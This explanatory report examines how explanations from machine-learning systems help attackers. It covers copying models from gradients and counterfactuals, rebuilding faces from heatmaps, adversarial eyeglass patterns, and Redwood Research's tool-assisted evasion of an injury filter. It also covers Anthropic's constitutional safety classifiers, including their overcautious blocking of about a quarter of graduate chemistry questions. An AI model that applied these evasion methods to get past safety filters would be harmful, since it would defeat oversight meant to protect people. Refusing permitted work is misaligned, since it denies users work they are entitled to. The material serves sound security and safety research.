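An explanation that the system supplies can save the attacker the trouble of building an imitation by trial and error. A small example shows how much it can reveal. Suppose a system measures three properties of an input and calculates a total:

f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 5x₃

The system accepts an input if its weighted sum is 10 or more. The attacker knows this rule but not the weights. He submits (1, 1, 1), which scores 2 − 3 + 5 = 4, so the system refuses it.

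If the system returns a gradient as its explanation, the attacker learns how quickly the total changes as each property increases. Here, one query gives him the gradient (2, −3, 5), which is the complete list of weights.

If the system returns only scores, he can submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The scores are 2, −3 and 5, so he gets the same list in three queries. If the formula also had a hidden constant, he would need a fourth. If the system returned only verdicts, he would need more queries, because he learns from each refusal only that the total was below 10.

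Once he has the weights, he can work out what to change without sending another query. His first input was 6 points short. He can make up the difference by raising the third property by 1.2, whereas he would have to raise the first by 3.

Many classifiers turn the total into a probability, which makes the weights only slightly harder to recover. With the usual formula, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. If an input gets a probability of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the gradient is (0.32, −0.48, 0.80). Dividing by 0.16 gives the weights (2, −3, 5) again. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one gradient and one score are therefore enough to recover the weights.

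The same arithmetic applies to a picture, but with many more weights. For a simple model of this kind that classifies digits in 784-pixel images, Milli and colleagues needed one query to recover the weights with a gradient, compared with 784 without one.

Some small neural networks behave like a different weighted sum in each region of the input space, so the gradient stays the same within a region and changes at its edge. An attacker can use that change to work out the weights of one hidden unit, except for a plus or minus sign that can be settled afterwards. Milli and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and under some assumptions about the weights, the number of queries the attacker needs depends on the number of hidden units and not on the number of pixels.

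A more general method, used for larger networks, trains a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. Copying a medium-sized object-recognition network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two much larger networks, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy only about tenfold. For one of these, gradients helped very little when the attacker's copy used a different type of network from the original.

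Gradients can also make up for a lack of suitable data. In one test, the attacker had no pictures of digits and submitted random noise instead. The resulting copy of the model reached 84 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, but only 71 per cent after 10,000 queries without them.

A copy is useful for evasion only if inputs that fool it also fool the original. Milli and colleagues measured how well their copies classified ordinary pictures, but didn't test this. The attack on Amazon's face service showed that information can carry over between different face models, but that attacker could use the service's scores to correct his work.

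### Copying a model from counterfactual explanations

In the three-property example, a counterfactual explanation can reveal as much as a gradient. The nearest accepted input to (1, 1, 1), by straight-line distance, is about (1.32, 0.53, 1.79). The changes of 0.32, −0.47 and 0.79 are in the same proportions as the weights, so one counterfactual explanation shows the attacker the exact direction in which to move. Because the threshold is known, the attacker can also calculate the weights.

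An explanation written for a person would probably be simpler, such as "raise the third property by 1.2". That gives the attacker one accepted input on the decision boundary, (1, 1, 2.2), but not the other weights. Three such points are enough to determine the boundary if they don't lie on one line. The simpler advice is easier to follow and makes the model harder to copy, but it is still enough for anyone who wants to get this particular input accepted.

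Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used predictions and counterfactual explanations to train copies of models. On census data about people's incomes, according to Oksuz and colleagues, the copy agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how common each value was, such as each age or occupation, but not which values tended to occur together. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the data could do better than an older attack that used the data's full distribution and eight times as many labelled examples.

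Giving each person several different counterfactual explanations made the attackers' copies of the model better. Honest users may need several options, since a loan applicant who can't earn more might be able to borrow less. But each extra option also gives an attacker another point near the model's decision boundary.

A copy trained on both counterfactual explanations and ordinary examples can put the decision boundary in the wrong place, because the explanations lie close to the boundary while the ordinary examples may be far away on the other side. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes ways to correct this error. Oksuz and colleagues review another method, in which the attacker requests a counterfactual explanation of the first counterfactual and so obtains points on both sides. Later researchers used the best possible counterfactual explanations to build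 copies of decision trees and random forests that give exactly the same outputs as the originals.

These studies mostly used tables of data, such as age and income. They don't show that an attacker could copy a modern face extractor from counterfactual explanations a bank might give, such as "without the sunglasses, you would have matched".

### Rebuilding a face from a heatmap

In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who tries to rebuild someone else's photo from a system's prediction and heatmap for it. The attacker might get these from a data breach or because the person shared them online. This attack is a danger to the honest user, but it doesn't involve getting past a login.

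In the main experiment, the system judged people's emotions from their faces, as software for monitoring drivers or classrooms might. Its prediction was a probability for each of six emotions. The attacker sent his own collection of face pictures to the system and trained a neural network to turn the outputs back into the pictures. He could then apply the trained network to the victim's prediction and heatmap.

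Zhao and colleagues measured success by training a separate face recogniser on the original photos and counting how often it identified the person in the rebuilt picture. People were correctly identified up to 33 times as often when the attack used the heatmap and the prediction as when it used the prediction alone. The improvement was up to 2.4 times when the system's task was to identify people in a collection of 1,000 celebrities.

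The figure of 33 is so high partly because six emotion probabilities reveal very little about whose face it is. Many people can look equally happy, and the pictures rebuilt from predictions alone looked similar for different faces. A heatmap adds information about where things are in the image. Zhao and colleagues got better results when their network processed the heatmap as an image than when it received the same values as a plain list.

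How much a heatmap revealed also depended on its type. The most revealing heatmaps multiplied each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so they contained a distorted version of the photo itself. Plain gradients revealed less. Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces blurry heatmaps, revealed more than plain gradients but less than the first type, so blurrier heatmaps weren't necessarily safer. Supplying a separate heatmap for every possible emotion raised the improvement to as much as 39 times.

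An impostor at a face login could not simply use this method to see the customer's face, because it reconstructs the photo given to the system, which is the one he submitted. A heatmap comparing his photo with the customer's stored photo might reveal something about her, but the models that Zhao and colleagues attacked classified single pictures and made no such comparison. A heatmap stolen from the customer's own successful login would be a more direct threat, much like a stolen template.

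The risk extends beyond pictures. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers sent their own records to commercial machine learning services to learn how the inputs affected the explanations. They then worked backwards from another person's explanation to estimate the private details in that person's record. A company that protects its customers' applications could still reveal the same information by emailing the explanations around the office.

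### Making explanations noisy or coarse

An operator could try to make explanations less useful to attackers by blurring them, adding noise or leaving out detail. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of noise. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which produces a cleaner heatmap by averaging the gradients for many slightly altered copies of a picture. The averaged gradients were practically as useful for copying a model as the originals. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, simple changes to the explanations altered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

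Noise designed for privacy has worked better. Differential privacy adds random noise so that an output reveals little about any one person's record. When researchers generated counterfactual explanations this way, the attacker's copy of the model was little better than one built without them. A study of 15 explanation methods tested defences against attackers trying to discover whose data had trained a model. The defences reduced this leak by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average, by the researchers' own measure.

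These tests measured copying and privacy, and the results may not apply to evasion. In the three-property example, suppose the system replaces (2, −3, 5) with the message "raising the third property would help most". The attacker can no longer recover the weights but still knows what to change. A defence that removes this information would also remove what an honest user needs.

Adding noise to the explanations a system supplies doesn't affect explanations that attackers generate themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that returned only predictions. The attacker trained a separate explainable model, learned to estimate the explanation heatmap from the prediction, and used that estimate to reconstruct the face. This identified people up to 2.15 times as often as using the prediction directly.

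## Whether a face match can be explained in terms people understand

A program can use gradients and heatmaps even if they mean nothing to a person. Customers logging in by face need reasons they recognise, such as a beard, glasses or the angle of the head. Whether the bank can truthfully give such reasons depends on how the face matcher works.

Early systems used properties that people could name. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) describes how automatic fingerprint matching began by copying human examiners, and face recognition by using specific points on the face. Neural networks then replaced these methods. Developers train the networks to tell people apart, and nobody chooses what each number in a template stands for. Accuracy improved, and in NIST's tests the best system failed to find an enrolled person in 0.2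 per cent of searches in 2018, down from 4.1 per cent in 2014.

The verdict depends on the distance between two templates, and that gives the network no reason to reserve one number for beards and another for noses. Suppose a template had only two numbers, b for how bearded a face is and w for how wide it is. Now replace them with

(b + w)/√2 and (b − w)/√2

Each new number mixes the two properties, so neither number matches a property people can name. The distances between faces stay the same, though. Faces at (3, 1) and (1, 1) are 2 apart, and in the new numbers they are at (2.83, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), which are also 2 apart. The system therefore accepts and rejects the same people as before. The template still records the beard, but as a direction in which both numbers rise together. A template of 512 numbers can mix its properties in infinitely many ways without changing the distances.

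### Beards, glasses and noses in a template

Researchers find out which properties a template contains by training a second program to guess them from the numbers alone. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues did this in *Beyond Identity* (2020) for 113 labels from two photo collections. They used FaceNet templates of 128 numbers and ArcFace templates of 512 numbers, and tested the program on people who weren't in its training photos. The table gives some of their results for photos of celebrities. Guessing at random would score 50 per cent.

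| Label | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Wearing eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| High cheekbones | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

The program guessed 39 of the 113 labels with more than 90 per cent accuracy on at least one of the two networks. Another 35 passed 90 per cent when Terhörst and colleagues counted only the half of the guesses with the highest confidence.

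The easiest properties to read from the template were often ones that a face matcher is supposed to ignore, such as hairstyle, beard and glasses. Noses and face shapes, which a person might mention when comparing two faces, were harder to read, but they may still be in the template. People may disagree about what counts as a pointy nose, and Terhörst and colleagues warn that their program may have missed a pattern.

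A property can also be readable from a template without affecting the verdict. Finding glasses in a template doesn't show that taking them off would change the match. Some guesses may also depend on something other than the labeled property. Hardly any of the men in the celebrity photos wore lipstick, for example, so a program that guesses "lipstick" may partly be guessing sex.

### One trait, many numbers

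Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, looked for traits in the individual numbers that a network produces from a photo of a face. They used 22,357 photos of 3,531 people and a network that produces 512 numbers per photo. Using all 512, they could predict sex correctly 91.1 per cent of the time and the sideways angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. They then repeated the tests with random selections of the numbers.

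Face matching still worked well with few numbers left. With 16, the system had about a 95 per cent chance of rating a pair of photos of the same person as more alike than a pair of photos of different people. With two, the chance was 72 per cent. But predictions of head angle were already no better than guessing when 32 numbers were left.

On average, differences between people accounted for 69.1 per cent of the variation in a single number, while sex accounted for 0.45 per cent and head angle for 0.2 per cent. So almost any number helps to tell people apart, but no single number represents a feature such as a beard. Parde and colleagues conclude that the meaning lies in directions across the whole template, as in the two-number example.

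Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found units in a face network that responded selectively to particular identities, which is some evidence that a match can be explained in terms people understand. But telling a customer that she resembles a stranger from the training photos would be of little use, because she can't check or change that.

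*SCOUT* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It breaks a template into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one face, and looks for those that match concepts a person has named. It then changes one feature at a time and measures the effect, using a program that turns altered templates back into faces. Testing features this way gives stronger evidence than guessing their labels. To explain a refusal, though, a bank would also have to show that the feature had moved the customer's score across the threshold.

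### Patterns on a pair of glasses

A face match can depend on a pattern that means nothing to people. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) had three team members wear eyeglass frames printed with computer-generated patterns. The researchers knew everything about the two networks they were trying to fool. One network identified the person in a photo from 10 enrolled people, and the other from 143. Without the frames, both networks recognised all three wearers in every photo.

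Wearing the frames, a 41-year-old white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 per cent of his photos, and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man equally often. Two other attempts succeeded in every photo, and two more succeeded in only about one in six. When a match also required a minimum confidence from the network, the success rate of the Jovovich impersonation fell to 48 per cent and that of the two weakest attempts fell to zero.

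Face templates usually contain very clear information about sex, yet a coloured pattern on a pair of glasses, covering about 6 per cent of the picture, outweighed it and caused a man to be matched to Jovovich. Nobody who met him would have said the glasses made him look like her. A faithful explanation of the match would have to describe the arrangement of colours, and there is no word for the property that made it work.

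The same experiment suggests that properties people can name matter too. The smaller network kept recognising one wearer until he put on larger frames. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because he was the only person with glasses in its training photos, so the network treated any glasses as evidence that the wearer was him.

The test had only three wearers in one room, and a bank's login compares two faces instead of choosing from a list. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, reports that checks for fakes can catch flat accessories like these, which also work less well against commercial systems. But people and networks still match faces differently. In 2026, Kim and colleagues generated faces that Amazon's service matched to the targets even though the faces didn't look like them.

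### Heatmaps for two faces

A heatmap for a face match has to cover two pictures. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, argue that the map should show why the system rates the two faces as similar or dissimilar, not just which areas are important. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes maps that use one range of colours for similar regions and another for dissimilar ones, with a table of how much each region contributed. In one example, the map marks the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar.

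Researchers check such maps with deletion tests, which cover parts of the face to see how much the similarity falls. Suppose two photos have a similarity of 0.80. If covering the nose cuts this to 0.50 and covering the chin only cuts it to 0.78, a faithful map should be brighter on the nose than on the chin. An insertion test starts with a covered face and uncovers the supposedly important parts first, to see how quickly the similarity rises.

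*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) uses both tests. The most important regions were usually the nose and eyes, and covering them sharply reduced the similarity between photos of different people. This is decent evidence that the system's score depends on parts of the face that people can name.

But knowing that a match relied on "the eyes" doesn't explain it, because that could mean their shape, a shadow across them or a texture too fine to see. *Frequency Matters* (2025) notes that image networks use patterns that people can't perceive. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) similarly object that heatmaps in general show where the evidence came from but not whether it is a reliable reason that somebody could act on.

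It is also doubtful whether heatmaps help people understand a match. *Why do These Match?* (2019) tested this with software that compares images other than faces. People had to guess which of several pairs the software would rate as the better match. On one set of images, heatmaps reduced their accuracy from 66.0 to 56.7 per cent, although every participant who saw the maps called them helpful. On the other set, they raised it from 42.0 to 53.8 per cent. Asking customers whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it works. The review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) lists measures of trust and decision quality among the things the field still needs to develop.

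### Written reasons

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can compare two faces and explain their conclusions in writing. These explanations are much easier to read than a heatmap, but the models can easily make them up.

Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, on 10,000 pairs of photos. Half the pairs showed the same person, and many showed faces from difficult angles. Even when a model's verdict was right, its explanation often relied on features that were invented or could not be verified from the photos. In one correct match, GPT-4o cited similarities in the nose, hairline, ears and eyes, although one photo showed the face from the side and the other from the front.

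The researchers then gave the language models the results of ordinary face matchers. With the scores alone, GPT-4o correctly identified 69.0 per cent of the same-person pairs and 76.9 per cent of the different-person pairs. When it also received the matchers' decisions, these figures rose to 75.1 and 98.6 per cent. The explanations didn't become consistently more faithful, which is unsurprising because the matchers had made their decisions by comparing templates and a different model generated the explanations. A commercial matcher that produced no explanations correctly identified 99.69 per cent of the same-person pairs and all the different-person pairs.

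Sony and colleagues give examples of invented features but do not report how many there were. They mainly measured how well the wording separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and they acknowledge that consistent wording can still contain invented details.

A bank could instead let the language model make the decision itself, but language models are less accurate than specialised matchers at the strict settings a login needs. Estrada-Real and colleagues tested four newer models on 200,000 pairs. At the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, the best model, Gemma 4, had an error rate of 1.3 per cent, against 5.6 per cent or more for three specialised matchers. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, however, it rejected 21.4 per cent of genuine pairs, while the specialised matchers rejected about 6 per cent. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language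 Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) also found that such models lag behind specialised ones where high precision matters.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also passed the scores from two models to a third, which made the final decision. Adding the two models' written reasons barely changed the results. In one of the best combinations, the error rate was 1.17 per cent with scores alone and 1.24 per cent with scores and reasons. The researchers point out that the reasons may still be useful to people.

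No one can check a written explanation of a face match against a correct answer, because the labels on photo pairs identify the people but don't explain why the faces match. *VerLM* (2026) presents a model trained to explain face matches, but according to Estrada-Real and colleagues, another language model wrote the explanations it was trained on. The sample explanations in *VerLM* repeat the same features for different pairs, including an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes and fair skin. Terhörst and colleagues found that "oval face" was among the hardest labels to read from a face template.

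People may not catch the mistakes. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers judged AI-written descriptions of images in general, with 15 seconds for each. In one example of a hard-to-spot error, the median response took 2.3 seconds, which suggests that many people accepted the description without checking it. A border guard who reads that two faces have matching cheekbones might also accept it without checking.

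### Checks for fake faces

A login's check for masks, prints and screens is a separate decision from the match, so it needs a separate explanation.

Biometric Update's *Researcher shows progress on explainability in biometric PAD systems* reports on work by Ana Sequeira, a researcher at INESC TEC in Porto. Her team compared two detectors of fake faces, one trained on the kind of fake used in the test and the other trained on every other kind. In several cases both detectors reached the correct verdict, but heatmaps showed that they relied on different parts of the picture. A person would probably look at the edge where a mask meets its surroundings. The detector trained on that kind of fake relied on roughly that area, but the other didn't. An explanation such as "We noticed the edge of a mask" could therefore be true of one detector and false of the other, even though both had caught the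 same mask.

Most explanations at a login are simpler than this, such as "move closer", "too dark" or "remove your glasses". An honest customer can act on them in a few seconds.

Someone holding up a mask or a screen can follow the same prompts, but he doesn't learn from them what distinguishes his mask from skin. Some prompts even hinder attackers. In the experiment by Sharif and colleagues, a prompt to remove glasses would have made the wearers take off the pattern that fooled the network.

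The bigger risk is that the prompts reveal which check an impostor failed. He might have 10 masks, only one of which passes the check for fakes, and 10 versions of the customer's face to put on them, only one of which passes the match. If every failure produces the same message, he may have to try all 100 combinations. If the login distinguishes "not a live face" from "face not recognised", he can find the right mask first and then the right face, in at most 19 attempts. Real masks and faces aren't this independent, but any system that reports its checks separately lets an attacker work on them one at a time.

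A bank can avoid this by prompting customers about distance and lighting but using one message for the other two failures. Some honest customers would then miss an explanation that could help them. For example, a woman whose glasses reflect a lamp might want to know that the system mistook her face for one shown on a screen.

Measuring the effect of prompts on attackers' success would require giving people the same masks and screens, showing prompts to only half of them, and comparing how many in each half got through. Sequeira's comparison covered heatmaps rather than messages to users, so it doesn't answer the question.

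### Explanations that only a program can use

Before testing the printed glasses, Sharif and colleagues simulated attacks in which a program could change any pixel of the face in a digital photo. The 20 simulated attackers succeeded in every attempt to pass as somebody else. The average change was 1.7 brightness levels on a scale that normally has 256, so a person would probably not have noticed it.

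The program found these changes from the network's gradient, which gave it an exact instruction for every pixel. Some heatmaps also display the gradient, but a customer who saw one would see a cloud of coloured dots, perhaps denser around the eyes, and would have no idea what to do.

The attacker still has to get those exact pixels into the system. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned their patterns, the average error was 22.9 levels, far more than the changes themselves. An impostor standing in front of a camera therefore can't make much use of such a precise explanation, but someone who can submit image files directly can. Practising on an imitation of the model, as in the attack that used LIME, doesn't remove this obstacle. Chatbot users don't face it, because they submit their text exactly as they wrote it.

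## A text filter tested by people with an explanation tool

If an explanation shows an attacker which word in his text counted against him, he can change it by hand and try again. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, timed people attacking a text filter with and without a tool that exposed some of the filter's workings. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that people took an average of 20 minutes to get one bad sentence past the filter without the tool and 13 minutes with it.

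The experiment predates ChatGPT, and the filter was a model with 304 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the times don't carry over to filters now in use. The comparison between people who had the tool and people who didn't is still useful.

### The filter and its task

The team wanted a filter that almost never failed, and they chose a task where ordinary people could recognise a failure. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The filter then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model wrote another.

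An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

The threshold was very strict, at about 0.2 per cent. In a test on 100,033 sentences, the original filter missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries, but it rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. These rejections mattered little here because the language model could always write another sentence. A person whose harmless requests were refused that often would want to know why.

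The attackers were paid contractors who had to write or rewrite a story so that someone got hurt in the last sentence but the filter still let the story through. In the main tests, two other contractors checked whether each rewritten story still contained the injury, and a third settled any disagreement.

### What the contractors saw

All the contractors could see the filter's score. Daniel Ziegler, who led the team, said in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the score was the main information available to contractors without the tool. It gave them some sense of whether a change had brought them closer to evading the filter.

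One of the two features that the tool added was yellow highlighting on the words most likely to affect the score. The highlighting was a feature attribution based on the size of the gradient for each word.

The contractor could also click on a word to get a list of replacements. A publicly available language model generated words that fit the sentence, and the tool sorted them by how much each would lower the score. Each suggestion was close to a counterfactual explanation.

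The tool couldn't check whether a new version still described an injury, so the contractor had to. An example in the paper shows how keeping the injury in the text conflicted with lowering the score. A story about searching a ruin full of bodies started at 0.67, and suggested replacements brought it down to 0.066. The writer then added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. More suggestions cut it to 0.0059, and another edit by hand raised it to 0.072. After 23 minutes it reached 0.002, just low enough to pass. This is the hill climbing that Adler used against face matchers, with a person checking that the text kept its intended meaning.

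### How much time the tool saved

The team timed attacks on the original filter and on a version that had gone through adversarial training, which means retraining a model on the failures that attackers have found. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Filter | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 35% |
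| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 41% |

The savings in the last column come from

(20 − 13) / 20 = 0.35

(44 − 26) / 44 ≈ 0.41

The intervals with and without the tool don't overlap in either row, so the tool very probably saved time. But the intervals are too wide for the rise from 35 to 41 per cent to mean much. If the true averages lay at the ends of their intervals, the saving on the retrained filter could be as low as 6 per cent or as high as 64.

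These figures come from the latest version of the paper and match the full text in the conference proceedings. In the abstract on the conference's website, Ziegler and colleagues still write that adversarial training tripled the time needed without the tool. Their word in the full text, "doubling", is more accurate, since 44 is 2.2 times 20.

Retraining the filter changed the time needed to beat it more than the tool did. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the retrained filter, longer than a contractor without the tool needed to beat the original.

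### What counted as a failure

Many of the filter's failures were borderline. In one story, a man agrees to send a text message about the weather if he manages to wound somebody, and the last sentence is a text message about snow. In another, a dead character sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. Both counted as missed injuries.

The people who checked the sentences disagreed about 10.2 per cent of the attackers' examples, compared with 0.39 per cent of ordinary ones. In the final tests, the checkers had to answer yes or no, because a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them had led to the "unsure" option being left out.

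This limits what the times can show about more serious attacks. Someone who wants a weapon recipe gains nothing from a text that only hints at one. Clear failures took longer to find, even with the tool. One researcher needed about an hour to get an unambiguous death past the filter. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research's reassessment from later in 2022, describes a similar example that took about 40 minutes. The team guessed that the tool saves a larger share of the time on clear failures, because this example took several rounds of replacing words, but they didn't time anyone attempting it without the tool.

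### How much of the saving came from the explanation

The tool explained the filter's decisions and proposed the next edit, so some of the 35 per cent saving came from having less writing to do. Redwood Research acknowledged that it hadn't analysed the tool's features separately. One of them was the highlighting, which Ziegler described to Filan as "a rough guide". He also said that contractors with the tool started from an existing violent story. If those without it had to invent their own, that would explain part of the difference too.

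The experiment could also understate how much disclosure helps attackers, because everyone saw the score. A contractor who saw only "blocked" might have needed much longer than 20 minutes. Separating these effects would take at least four groups: one shown only verdicts, one shown scores, one shown scores and highlighting, and one shown scores, highlighting and the replacement list.

An attacker who can see scores could have a program build the replacement list from the scores alone, though the program would use a query for every word it tried.

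*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation because it included a control group that received none. Participants edited hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence in its classification of them as genuine or fake. One model added up fixed weights for each word. Participants who had seen these weights during their training lowered this model's confidence more than the control group did.

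The other model was BERT, a neural network whose output depends on how words are used together. Popular ways of explaining its individual decisions gave people no advantage over the control group. But people could manipulate BERT effectively after seeing the word weights of a simpler model trained to imitate it, which summarized what BERT generally responded to. An attacker may be able to get such a summary by training an imitation of the system, as Garcia and colleagues did for face logins. The study measured changes in confidence, and a less confident model may still give the same verdict.

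An earlier experiment with trivia questions found a similar pattern. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions that people could answer but a computer couldn't. The writers saw the computer's guesses, with the most influential words in the question highlighted. One of the two systems they attacked matched words, like a search engine, and changing the highlighted words often fooled it. After one writer removed a phrase containing "ellipse" and "parabola", for example, it answered "sphere" instead of "conic section". The other system was a neural network. In one case, a writer kept editing the highlighted words but couldn't fool it and gave up.

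Unlike Redwood's stories, these questions were not borderline. In a test, experienced players answered 89.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent of ordinary questions. But every writer saw the highlights and nobody timed them, so Wallace and colleagues can't show how well the writers would have done without the highlights. Several writers found the interface most useful for spotting clues that appeared in many older questions, which the computer recognised at once. Much like the word weights in the hotel experiment, this showed the writers how the system tended to behave.

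A likely reason for the pattern is that highlighted words are a better guide when the system treats words separately. In a neural network, the effect of changing one word depends on the others, so the highlighting can be out of date after a single edit. Redwood's tool avoided this problem by recalculating the score for each possible replacement. If this explanation is right, the replacement list probably saved more time than the highlighting did, though only a test with separate groups could confirm it.

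### Using the same tool to strengthen the filter

The team built the tool to find failures they could train the filter on. At the speeds they measured on the retrained filter, 100 hours of work would produce about 230 failures with the tool and 136 without it. The contractors also reported that the task was much more frustrating without the tool.

The retraining used 4,904 examples written with the tool, 1,492 written without it and 12,514 that a language model had produced by paraphrasing earlier ones. Each addition made the filter harder to beat, so the tool doesn't account for all of the doubling in attack times. The gain was limited to deliberate attacks. On ordinary sentences, the filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries both before and after the retraining.

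In its reassessment, Redwood Research judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its original announcement had been too positive. The filter still failed badly on some clear cases. It put the chance of injury at 0.10 per cent, below the threshold, for the violent death that had taken 40 minutes to write. The team also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, so an outsider with a different trick might not have been slowed down.

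The team thought they should have paid the contractors for clear failures instead of borderline ones, and retrained the filter after every small batch of attacks, which would have forced the contractors to find new tricks. They still considered strong attack tools necessary for testing a filter properly.

A company can benefit from such a tool without showing it to users. Its own testers can have full access to the model and unlimited queries, while outsiders see only a verdict. In Redwood's experiment, after the retraining, an outsider who could see scores would have needed 44 minutes per failure without the tool, instead of 26 with it. But keeping the tool private would also slow independent researchers who look for weaknesses in order to report them, unless the company gave them access.

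## Whether safety filters decide on concepts people recognise

Redwood's filter learned what counts as an injury from labelled examples. Developers of many newer filters start from written rules, so they can easily tell a blocked user which rule applied, for example "blocked because it asks for a weapon recipe". That explanation is faithful only if the filter blocked the request because it asked for a weapon recipe.

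### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its filters from a list of plain-language rules that it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives part of a list about chemical weapons as an example. Under these rules, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

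The developers teach the filter these rules through examples instead of programming them in. A language model without safety training writes requests that fit each item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples to make them more varied, and the developers add a stock of ordinary harmless requests. They then train another language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. Because the filter learns from examples, it may learn something its developers didn't intend. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the list makes the filter's intended behaviour easy to read.

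One filter checks the request and another checks Claude's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. It can therefore stop an answer before anything harmful has appeared. An accurate explanation to the user would then be, for example, that the answer seemed likely to include a weapon recipe, not that it contained one.

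An early version of the filter refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. The developers then expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds, among other changes. The improved version blocked more than 95 per cent of test attacks, while Claude without it blocked 14 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent.

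*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which flagged 0.05 per cent of requests in a month-long trial alongside Claude's real traffic. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that it adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed and reduces refusals of harmless requests by 87 per cent.

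The 87 per cent comes from comparing the new figure with the 0.38 from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design and two intermediate ones.

| Design | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 0.038% | 150% |
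| A small filter first, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final 2026 design | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this comparison, the final design refused requests about a third less often than the older one and slightly more often than either intermediate design. Its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run. The paper counts everything the filter flagged, so some of the refused requests may have been harmful, although Anthropic's summary calls them harmless.

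### Where the decision departs from the rules

A filter that refuses few requests overall may still refuse many from people whose work comes close to a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues tested their filter on chemistry questions from two exam-style question sets. It wrongly blocked 1.50 per cent of those from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05 per cent of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Neither set asks for help with weapons. A likely explanation is that advanced chemistry questions resemble the harmful examples used to train the filter, whatever their purpose.

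If the filter blocks a chemistry student's question for this reason, telling her "you asked about weapons" would be false and would give her nothing to fix. A faithful explanation would have to say what in her question resembled a harmful one. Honest users most need explanations of mistakes like this, but these are also the riskiest to explain, because a faithful reason shows an attacker a flaw that the company may not know about. Explaining a block that follows the filter's rule is less useful to an attacker, since it only repeats a rule that the company may already have published.

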